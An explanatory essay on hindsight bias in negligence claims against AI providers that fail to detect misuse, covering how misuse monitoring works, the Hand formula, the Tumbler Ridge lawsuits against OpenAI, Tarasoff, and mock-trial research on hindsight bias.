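# Hindsight Bias and the Liability of AI Providers for Misuse They Failed to Detect

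## What does it mean to say that an AI provider should have caught misuse?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop and run AI services that people use mostly by exchanging written messages. A few users prepare crimes with them, such as fraud, cyberattacks and sometimes killings. These companies, called providers, can check conversations for harmful use, and the large ones do. The checks, both automated and human, are called misuse monitoring. When they fail and somebody gets hurt, the victims may sue and a public authority may investigate. In either case, the complaint is that the provider should have noticed and acted.

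Anyone who examines a complaint that a provider should have caught misuse already knows how things ended, which the provider's staff did not know when they made their decisions. Psychologists have found that people who know an outcome see it as more probable, and easier to foresee, than it looked beforehand. They call this hindsight bias, and it can make a reasonable decision look careless.

Saying that an AI provider should have caught misuse raises a factual question about where in the monitoring the dangerous user got through and a legal question about whether letting the user through was careless.

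### How misuse monitoring works

Monitoring starts with software such as classifiers, which sort text into categories and flag conversations that may break the provider's rules. Anthropic, in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), described its classifiers as versions of Claude, each set up to look for one type of violation, with several running at once during a conversation. OpenAI, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), listed other tools, including blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

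Some of the software works on whole accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, because some misuse, such as an automated propaganda campaign, looks harmful only in aggregate. Anthropic has used this method on the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, with staff reviewing the users identified from the summaries.

Reviewers at OpenAI then read the flagged conversation and look at the surrounding exchanges and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for a closer look.

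The provider may then steer or block a reply, warn the user, close the account, or do nothing. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, reported two newer steps short of a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. The most serious step is a referral, in which the provider reports a user to the police without a police request. OpenAI refers a user when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, means or time.

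Outsiders know little about how often any of this happens. The trade journalist Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI published that figure without the number of users or conversations behind it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it is high or low. OpenAI has promised a fuller safety report for early 2027. Companies also publish only part of their rules for making referrals. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo, et al., 2026) reviewed 27 public documents from six American companies and found that only OpenAI stated that a person decides whether to refer, and that no company published the specific facts that settle the decision. A plaintiff who wants to argue that a provider broke its own threshold will probably have to obtain that threshold from internal records.

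A dangerous user can get through at four places, and the complaint changes with the place.

1. **The software never flags the conversation.** No member of staff has seen anything, so the complaint has to be about the design of the detection. OpenAI concedes that a single message may look harmless when the longer pattern does not. A more sensitive classifier would catch more, and it would also pull in more harmless people. Anthropic describes the engineering problem as screening trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) while limiting enforcement against benign content.
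2. **The software flags the conversation and nobody reads it, or nobody reads it in time.** Here the complaint is about staffing and about which flags come first in the queue. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* the company described its reviewers of threats to others as "a small team".
3. **A reviewer reads the conversation and judges it to be below the threshold.** The provider has seen the words, and the dispute is over the reviewer's judgment or over the threshold itself. Banning and referring have separate thresholds, so a reviewer can find enough for a ban and too little for a call to the police. That is what happened before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.
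4. **The provider bans the user, who comes back.** OpenAI says that it bans a user's other accounts and takes steps to stop new ones. A plaintiff can argue that those steps were too weak, or that a ban was never going to be enough.

A dangerous user whom monitoring misses is a false negative, and any system that screens large numbers of people will produce some. A provider can miss such a user after doing everything a careful company would do, so a miss alone does not put the provider at fault.

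### The elements of negligence

In common law countries, saying that an AI provider should have caught misuse is usually a claim of negligence, which is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take the reasonable care they owed. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), an American study of how people judge accidents after the event, lists four things a plaintiff must prove: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and there was damage.

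Whether an AI provider has a legal duty to prevent misuse is disputed. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) start from the general rule that everyone must take reasonable care not to cause physical harm to people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. They think many courts would therefore at least hear a claim that a developer took too little care against misuse. But the person who misuses the AI is a third party, and Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts have generally found no duty to prevent harm by third parties. Exceptions apply in particular circumstances, such as when the defendant had custody of the wrongdoer or increased the danger. A plaintiff must show that one of these exceptions applies or persuade the court to start from the general rule of reasonable care.

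The plaintiff must also prove but-for causation, meaning that a ban or a referral to police would have prevented the harm. This is difficult because police may not act on a report, and a banned user may move to another service.

A negligence claim requires damage. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody, who may get a ticket but can't be sued for negligence. Likewise, nobody can sue a provider over a dismissed flag that came to nothing. This matters for hindsight bias because courts see only the dismissals that a disaster followed, and not the far larger number of similar ones, unless somebody introduces those as evidence.

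The remaining element is breach, where most of the problems with hindsight arise. The standard is objective. The jury compares the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in the same position, so not knowing about a commonly used monitoring technique would not excuse a provider. Matching the rest of the industry would not be enough either if the whole industry lagged behind. But Choi would not expect a reasonable developer to have adopted cutting-edge research that was not yet established in practice.

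Jurors must also judge breach on what the defendant knew or should have known before the injury. "Should have known" covers facts that a careful provider would have discovered, so a provider cannot protect itself by refusing to look. It does not cover anything that people learned only from the harm. A judgment is ex ante when it rests on what people knew or could have known before the harm, and ex post when it draws on knowledge of what happened. Negligence trials are awkward because, as Kamin and Rachlinski put it, they call for an ex post judgment of an ex ante probability. Jurors have to estimate how likely the harm was before it happened, although they already know that it did.

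### The Hand formula and the barge

Whether a provider should have caught misuse depends on a probability because lawyers commonly explain reasonable care as a comparison of costs and risks. The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside it. A tug came to move a barge from a neighbouring group, and two men from the tug readjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines badly. All six barges drifted off. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the bottom of the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo. The bargee, who was employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

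In *Carroll Towing*, the court blamed the bargee's absence for the sinking but not for the barges coming loose. Had he been aboard, he would have found the leak and called for help, and the two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The dispute over the owner's conduct was therefore about a missing lookout, which makes the case more relevant to misuse monitoring than its usual treatment as an algebraic formula would suggest.

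Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

Hand considered what made each quantity large or small, without assigning numbers. P rises in a storm, or in a crowded harbour where tugs are constantly shifting barges. In January 1944 the days were short and wartime traffic was heavy, so an owner could expect somebody to handle the lines carelessly in the haste. As for B, Hand allowed that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that the man had to go ashore sometimes. The Second Circuit held only that it was fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of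 daylight, unless he had an excuse, and left the question of nights open. The owner recovered in full for the collision damage but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

Hand estimated P using only facts that existed before the lines gave way, and did not infer that the barge had been likely to break loose because it did. This is the correct use of the ex ante method, though the method is easier to apply to barges, whose behaviour every harbour worker knew, than to a new kind of service.

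For a provider, L is the death or injury and P is its probability, given what staff saw or should have seen. B includes reviewers' wages and arguably also the burden that extra vigilance places on users who meant no harm. Rijo describes the case of a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed on information about his conversations, which allegedly concerned plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet, and his lawyer denies his guilt. The referral may have saved the son's life if the accusation is right, but if it is wrong, B should include the farmer's time in custody.

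Two jurors who agree about the cost, the harm and what the provider did can still reach opposite verdicts if they estimate P differently. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a second reading of every flag in some category would cost a provider $1 million a year and would prevent a $20 million harm that would otherwise occur. A juror who puts the yearly probability of the harm at 1 in 100 gets P × L = $200,000, which is less than the cost, so the provider was entitled to skip the second reading. A juror who puts it at 1 in 5 gets $4 million, so the provider was negligent.

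### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias raises people's estimates of P, the probability of harm in the Hand formula. Suppose a family plans a picnic on a forecast that gives a one-in-five chance of rain. It pours, and on the way home an uncle says anyone could have seen it coming, though that morning he would have said the chance was one in five. Kamin and Rachlinski, drawing on the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's work from 1975, describe two errors. People overestimate how probable the outcome was, and they overestimate how well the decision-maker could have foreseen it. A juror with hindsight bias may apply the Hand formula faithfully and still get the wrong answer because their estimate of P is too high. Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial suggests that the effect is large enough to change verdicts.

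Outcome bias is often confused with hindsight bias. People show outcome bias when they judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even though their estimate of the risk has not changed. Suppose two friends book the same holiday and both decline cancellation insurance because they put the chance of illness at one in a hundred. One falls ill and loses the fare. Their acquaintances call that friend foolish and the other sensible, while agreeing that the chance was one in a hundred for both. A juror makes the same mistake by accepting the provider's estimate of P and accepting that the precaution cost more than P × L, but finding the provider negligent anyway because somebody died.

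Good evidence about how rarely such conversations lead to violence might correct a juror whose estimate of P is too high, but it would not help a juror who already has P right.

Regulators, like juries, may have to judge a provider's decision knowing an outcome that the provider did not. Van der Merwe and colleagues set out three ways in which the law can push developers towards care: rules that a regulator sets in advance, penalties for companies that fail to comply, and damages that a court awards after harm. A regulator writing rules in advance cannot be biased by an outcome that has not happened yet. But a rule that requires "reasonable" or "adequate" measures leaves most of the decision to an official who must later judge whether a particular company's measures were good enough. Unlike a court in a negligence case, a regulator may be able to act without proof of injury, and so could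 examine decisions that ended harmlessly. In practice, though, a disaster is an obvious reason to open an investigation, and an official who opens one for that reason already knows who the attacker was and reads the old conversations with that in mind, much as a juror does.

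## What are courts being asked to decide about OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

In June 2025 OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account for breaking its usage policy and did not tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence, and whoever judges its silence will know about the deaths. The plaintiffs argue that their case doesn't depend on hindsight, because OpenAI's safety staff wanted to call the police in June 2025.

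### What OpenAI admits

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI's software had detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her because, based on what it "could see at that time", it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

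On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The B.C. government (2026) counted another 27 people wounded. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had a second account.

O'Leary wrote that under OpenAI's revised protocol, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if the company came across it now, an admission the plaintiffs will want a jury to hear. Since the revised criteria no longer require a stated target, means or time, the June 2025 conversations probably lacked at least one of the three.

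Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago", so at least part of the work came before the shooting. But her statement about how the new criteria would apply to this account came afterwards, and whoever worked that out knew whose account it was. Flexible criteria leave more to the reader's judgment, so that knowledge could have affected the conclusion. The early start may also hurt OpenAI, since a plaintiff can ask why it didn't apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. American courts restrict the use of later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, so a jury may never hear O'Leary's admission about this account used that way.

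Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account (NPR, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). He knew the result of that decision when he apologised. He did not say that the reviewers had been careless with the information they had, and a person can sincerely regret a decision that was reasonable when they made it.

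### What the safety staff wanted

It is much less certain that OpenAI staff debated alerting the police than that the company imposed the ban. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) relays a report by the news site TechCrunch that, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, staff debated alerting the police and decided against it. If that is right, people who had read the conversations disagreed about what to do.

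The first seven families to sue in California, on 29 April 2026, alleged that an OpenAI safety team had urged management to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders had only closed the shooter's account. People who were present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. According to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, these plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, then allegedly overruled the investigators.

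British Columbia, which sued on 21 September, blames Altman and other leaders for overruling the staff. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traced that allegation to OpenAI whistleblowers who had spoken to the *Journal*. One of the September plaintiffs, a teacher, attributes the decision to Lehane or someone under him only "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it first-hand. Nearly forty complaints may therefore rest on what a handful of people told reporters. No court had tested any of the allegations when the province sued (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

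Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said that they report to him, and that neither politics nor public relations played a part. But in the remarks that Bond quoted, he did not say whether any investigator had recommended a referral, and that matters more to the negligence claim than which executive turned it down.

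### What could OpenAI foresee in June 2025?

Both sides' accounts of the conversations may be true. OpenAI says it saw no planning that was both credible and imminent, while the plaintiffs say its investigators saw a credible threat. An investigator could believe that a user really might shoot people one day and still find no sign that she was about to.

One of the plaintiffs' own phrases fits that reading. In March 2026 the mother of a badly injured 12-year-old brought a separate claim in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, alleging that OpenAI knew of the shooter's "long-range planning of a mass casualty event" (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*). Long-range planning is close to the opposite of an imminent attack, and the attack was eight months away.

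If that is what the conversations contained, a court would have to decide whether a careful provider would have required a threat to be imminent before referring the user to the police. There are decent arguments on both sides. A threat that is months off gives the police more time to act, but it also gives the user more time to lose interest, so a provider that refers such users will send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI's own threshold doesn't settle the question, because the court has to apply the legal standard of reasonable care.

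The plaintiffs' best evidence would be a written recommendation from June 2025. Whoever wrote it could not have known about the February 2026 shooting, so it would show how the danger looked to a trained reader beforehand, which a jury would otherwise have to imagine. It would also undercut any defence that the risk was invisible.

It would not remove hindsight from the case, though. The whistleblowers spoke to the press after the shooting, and anyone who remembers being alarmed now does so knowing about the deaths. The messages and case notes that staff wrote during the review deserve more weight than anyone's later account.

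A court also has to compare a recommendation with the others the same team made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investigators asked for a police referral five times that summer. Their alarm about this user would then have been unusual, and management would have needed a good reason to overrule them. If they asked five hundred times and almost all the users harmed no one, one more request would be much weaker evidence about P, the probability of harm. Overruling the investigators could still have been careless, since the harm here was eight deaths and a phone call takes little effort, but the jury would need to see the other requests to judge that.

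Some of the plaintiffs' other claims rely more on hindsight. The April plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT was a defective product, built to go along with violent thoughts, and that the attack was "an entirely foreseeable result" of that design. An investigator's warning about one user does not help prove that the design made the attack foreseeable. Without evidence from before the attack that OpenAI expected its design to lead to violence, the plaintiffs are reasoning backwards from the shooting.

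Politicians reasoned backwards from the outcome too. Depner (2026) reported on 11 March that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, had already said that it looked as though OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. The province didn't have the conversations, and in September its attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still complaining that OpenAI had refused to hand them over. Eby knew that the company had banned the shooter and that she had gone on to kill. Those facts would make almost anyone suspect a mistake, but they don't show what the reviewers had read.

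OpenAI also asked the court to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, citing the RCMP's continuing investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American statute that restricts disclosure of electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco largely refused on 3 December 2026. As The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published so much. She allowed narrow redactions, chiefly of guidance on making weapons.

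Corley set 8 December for the release of the plaintiffs' amended complaints and their briefs. The complete logs are a separate exhibit, and the parties have yet to argue over how much of it to seal. The public's first official view of the conversations will therefore be the passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively. Whether or not they did, a reader of a complaint sees the worst lines together and already knows what followed, so the reader's task is very different from the one the reviewers had in June 2025.

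### Where to sue, and whether there was a duty

OpenAI has asked for dismissal on two separate grounds, and news reports on both describe them simply as motions to dismiss.

The September 2026 motions were about where the cases should be heard. A court can decline a case it has the power to hear if a court elsewhere is much better placed, a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported OpenAI's argument that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. OpenAI added that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Asked why the province was suing in California, Sharma said that the decision not to report was made there.

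These motions don't address whether OpenAI was careful, but the rulings on them could change which evidence and law apply. British Columbia's Apology Act prevents a court from treating an apology as proof of fault, so Altman's apology might help the plaintiffs less there. Californian precedents on duties to warn would not bind a Canadian judge. If the case went to trial, OpenAI might also look to the local institutions it lists for other causes of the attack.

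OpenAI argued later, in a separate motion, that it had no duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny, following TechCrunch, dates the motion to Monday 7 December 2026. On such a motion, the judge normally assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. So OpenAI is arguing, in effect, that even if its investigators recommended calling the police and its executives overruled them, the company owed the victims no legal duty to make the call. If the court agrees, the negligence claim over the failure to alert the police fails, and no jury will consider what the reviewers could foresee.

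OpenAI defended ChatGPT's replies in the same motion, saying that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI against the claim that its product was defective, but they may hurt its defense on monitoring, because a plaintiff can ask why so many refusals didn't lead the company to reconsider whether to call the police. How much they hurt depends on how many of the refusals came before the June 2025 decision.

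### The therapist's duty to protect

The closest California precedent for the plaintiffs' claim is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the state's supreme court decided in 1976. In 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

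People generally have no legal duty to prevent harm by third parties, but the court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. When a therapist "determines, or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine", that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps the situation calls for.

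The phrase "should determine" leaves much more room for hindsight than "determines." A therapist who determined that the patient was dangerous formed that view before the violence, so the plaintiff only has to prove that the therapist held it and did too little about it. If the therapist saw no danger, the plaintiff has to show that a competent colleague would have seen it, and the jury must imagine how that colleague would have judged the patient before the violence. Psychologists have used cases like this in experiments on hindsight bias.

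The judges in Tarasoff wrote that "proof, aided by hindsight, that he or she judged wrongly" was not enough to show that a therapist had been negligent. They did not have to work out how a jury would follow that instruction, because Tarasoff's parents alleged that the therapists had actually predicted the killing. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make the same kind of allegation about OpenAI's investigators, and it is the strongest part of their case because it avoids the same question about hindsight.

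In 1985, California's legislature narrowed the rule by statute, making a therapist liable for failing to protect others from a patient only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. This change removes most of the "should determine" branch. OpenAI used similar wording in its motion when it denied having the same "special duty to warn" as a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person".

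That sentence contains two objections. The first is that OpenAI is not its users' therapist. A therapist has met the patient, has training in assessing people and belongs to a profession whose standards a court can consult. OpenAI's staff will never know anything about most of its hundreds of millions of users, and no settled professional standard exists for deciding when a chat log shows that its author is dangerous. Without one, a jury applying "should determine" would have little to rely on except the outcome.

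The plaintiffs can reply that the objection is much weaker for the few users whose conversations staff have read. According to O'Leary, human reviewers considered this user and this question, and mental health experts now help OpenAI with difficult cases. A court could limit the duty to users whom a provider's reviewers had judged dangerous, which would exclude the many conversations that no one reads. But a provider could then avoid the duty by reviewing fewer conversations.

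The second objection is that the shooter may not have identified any victims. It is not clear from what OpenAI or the plaintiffs have said in public whether she identified anyone in June 2025. The investigators allegedly used the phrase "real people", which implies that they didn't think she was writing fiction, but doesn't identify a person or a school. If she named nobody, the plaintiffs would fail even under the rule for therapists, unless a court treated a group such as the students of one school as identifiable.

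*Tarasoff* is also a reason for caution about the province's claim that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The psychologist in Berkeley did call the police about a man who had said he would kill someone, and the call didn't save Tatiana Tarasoff. To prove causation, the plaintiffs have to show that a referral would probably have prevented the shooting, not just that it could have. That depends on what Canadian police would have done with a report from an American company about a teenager's conversations.

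### Florida State University and *Gavalas v. Google*

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software flagged conversations and people read them, so the main dispute is over the reviewers' decision and the threshold they used. The second account also led to a dispute over keeping a banned user from returning. Two other suits concern earlier steps in monitoring.

A widow is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. If nobody at the company read his conversations before the attack, she cannot point to an investigator who was alarmed by them. To blame the monitoring, she would have to argue that the software should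 have flagged him. Hindsight can most easily distort this kind of claim, about what OpenAI *should* have known. Florida's attorney general is also running a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting.

OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment, a defence the widow disputes, as Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defence fits a complaint about what ChatGPT wrote better than a complaint that the company overlooked a dangerous user.

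The Florida shooting may matter to the Tumbler Ridge cases, since it happened two months before OpenAI reviewed the other account. If the company knew by then that the accused Florida gunman had used ChatGPT, its reviewers had a new reason to take talk of gun violence seriously. A jury could properly count that against OpenAI, because the company would have known it at the time of the review.

In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father is suing over the death of his son, who killed himself after long conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. The father alleges that Google's systems had flagged the son's account 38 times. If so, the detection software worked, and the dispute is about whether anybody read the flags and what they should have done. The number of flags can't show that this account stood out until Google discloses how often its systems flag accounts. A system that marks every message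 on a sensitive subject might put as many flags on thousands of accounts whose owners come to no harm. The father's claim avoids one of the obstacles in Tumbler Ridge, because the person who died was Google's own user, not a stranger whom the user attacked.

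## How much does knowing the outcome change judgments of negligence?

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say their case doesn't depend on hindsight. How much that matters depends on how far knowing an outcome changes people's judgment. Psychologists have measured this since 1975, nearly always by giving two groups the same facts and telling only one group the outcome. On average, knowing the outcome modestly raises people's estimates of how likely it was. In mock trials, that has been enough to turn a minority in favor of liability into a majority, although some professionals who raised their risk estimates did not change their verdicts.

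### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) is a reprint of a 1975 paper that set the pattern for later studies. Israeli students read short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and Gurkha raiders from Nepal. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without being told what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Three of the four added sentences were false, so Fischhoff could test how being told an outcome changed the estimates, whether or not it had happened.

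In one run of the Gurkha passage, students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across the passages, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled its estimated odds. The effect was larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely beforehand. That is worrying for cases about rare events such as mass shootings, though none of Fischhoff's outcomes started below 6%, and a shooting by any particular user is far less probable than that.

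Unlike jurors, those students were free to use the outcome, so Fischhoff asked 80 more to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who didn't know the outcome, which is close to what a juror does when imagining a reviewer's view of a conversation. Here the gap between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't was 8.7 points. Telling people to ignore the outcome made so little difference that the change could have been due to chance.

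Fischhoff argued that when people learn an outcome, they immediately combine it with whatever else they know about the event, because they are trying to make sense of the whole. He called the result "creeping determinism". People don't notice the process because it feels natural, so jurors affected by it don't know to correct for it.

Hindsight also distorts memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. A former OpenAI investigator could therefore honestly remember more alarm in June 2025 than there was.

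### The drawbridge trial

Kamin and Rachlinski studied this question in a mock trial with 76 Stanford undergraduates. The city of Duluth had built a drawbridge over a river that carried no traffic in winter. It could pay an operator $100,000 a year to stay through the winter and raise the bridge if ice or debris piled up beneath it. A flood would cost $1 million. Under the Hand formula, the city had to hire the operator if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10%, so the students only had to estimate that probability.

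All 76 students listened to a half-hour recording with slides. For 25 of them it was a planning hearing, held before anything had gone wrong. The other 51 heard a trial, in which the city had not hired the operator, a loose barge had lodged under the bridge, ice had piled up behind it, and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told them to use the information available when the city made its decision. Six witnesses gave nearly identical evidence in both versions. A meteorologist reported that the river had reached dangerous levels on 14 occasions in 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years, and a retired inspector recalled four or five in forty years.

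At the hearing, 6 of the 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. At the trial, 29 of the 51 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring the operator.

About half of the trial group also heard warnings about hindsight. The judge reminded them that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, and the defence lawyer made a similar appeal. The city was held liable by 56.0% of these students and 57.7% of those who heard no warning. With only about 25 people on each side, the groups were too small to reliably detect even a 20-point benefit, so the result is weak evidence that warnings never work, though it does show that they can't be relied on. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that the students had listened without doing the exercise, since in the experiments that did reduce the bias, people had to state reasons why things might have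 turned out differently.

The probability estimates changed much less than the verdicts. Kamin and Rachlinski reported average estimates separately for students on each side of the verdict. Combined, they average about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial. A four-point rise would hardly matter if the threshold were 50%, but it was 10%, and many students' estimates were close to it. Doubling the odds, as Fischhoff's reports of an outcome did, raises an estimate of 6% to 11%, which changes the verdict to negligent. Doubling the odds from 1 in 10,000 changes the verdict only if the threshold is between 1 and 2 in 10,000.

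Hindsight bias about probability therefore decides the cases close to the threshold for negligence. No one will give a jury that threshold in a case against OpenAI, so it is hard to know in advance which cases are close to it.

Students may also have decided on liability first and then chosen a probability on the side of 10% that supported their decision, as Kamin and Rachlinski conceded. Those who wanted the operator put the risk at about 16% in the hearing and 18% in the trial, and those who didn't put it at about 7% in both. If students did choose their estimates this way, some of the effect could be outcome bias, because the flood would have made the city look careless however probable it was.

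The size of the effect is also uncertain. With samples this small, the true gap in verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. Kamin and Rachlinski left out the instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case, which may have widened the gap. The students gave their verdicts without deliberating. Those in the hearing condition decided what the city should do, while those in the trial condition decided whether to blame it, and these may be different tasks.

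A later mock trial, run by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington in 1998, produced almost the same result as the drawbridge experiment. Findings of negligence rose from 29% without knowledge of the outcome to 57% with it, according to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999), a sceptical review by a law professor at the University of Missouri. The effect in the drawbridge experiment was therefore probably not due to chance, even if its exact size was.

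### The therapist and the dangerous patient

Labine and Labine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, studied a situation much closer to reviewing chat logs than bridge safety is. They gave 297 community residents written cases about the treatment of potentially dangerous patients, modelled on the *Tarasoff* duty to protect a patient's likely victims. Some residents read that the patient became violent, some read that he did not, and the rest were not told the outcome. All of them rated how foreseeable violence had been, how reasonable the therapist's actions were, and whether the therapist was negligent.

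The residents who read that the patient became violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, and they were more likely to find negligence than either of the other groups. According to Peters, the therapist in these cases had already taken some precautions, such as alerting the police, and the question was whether she should have done more. OpenAI is in a similar position over Tumbler Ridge because it closed the shooter's account but did not call the police.

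Much like a therapist, a reviewer at an AI company may encounter troubling words and have to decide whether to tell anyone. But a therapist can ask the patient another question, which the reviewer usually can't do. That should make violence harder for the reviewer to foresee. A jury that overlooked this difference would be unfair to the provider in a way that Labine and Labine did not measure.

Researchers have cited *Davis v. Lhim* as a case in which hindsight might have affected a court. A psychiatric patient in Michigan shot his mother dead when she tried to stop him firing a shotgun in his aunt's house, and her estate sued his psychiatrist. The only recorded threat to her was a note from an emergency-room visit two years earlier, which said that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". The court relied on that note in holding that she was a foreseeable victim. The case can't prove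 bias, because nobody knows how the judges would have read the note if she had lived.

### Professionals who know the work

LeBourgeois, Pinals and colleagues (2007), in *Hindsight Bias Among Psychiatrists*, ran a similar test on 235 American psychiatrists, using two cases. In one, a 20-year-old man entered hospital with thoughts of killing people and was released at his own request after 12 days. In the other, an emergency-room psychiatrist sent a suicidal man home. About half of the psychiatrists learned that the first man stabbed someone to death five days after his release and that the second shot himself within two days. The others read the same files without the outcomes.

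The psychiatrists who knew the outcomes rated the patients' risk at release significantly higher. But they were not significantly more likely to say the care fell below the professional standard, the judgment a malpractice case depends on.

This result is only partly reassuring. Psychiatrists outside the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, the professional body for those who do court work, leaned towards finding negligence when they knew the outcome. LeBourgeois and colleagues calculated that they would have needed almost three times as many of these psychiatrists to tell whether the difference was real. Only 24% of the psychiatrists who received an invitation took part.

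Members of the Academy hardly changed their risk ratings when they knew the outcome. Their experience of court work may have protected them from hindsight bias. But they also gave higher risk ratings than their colleagues when they did not know the outcome, and they were more likely to find negligence in the violence case, so some of them may have been strict from the start.

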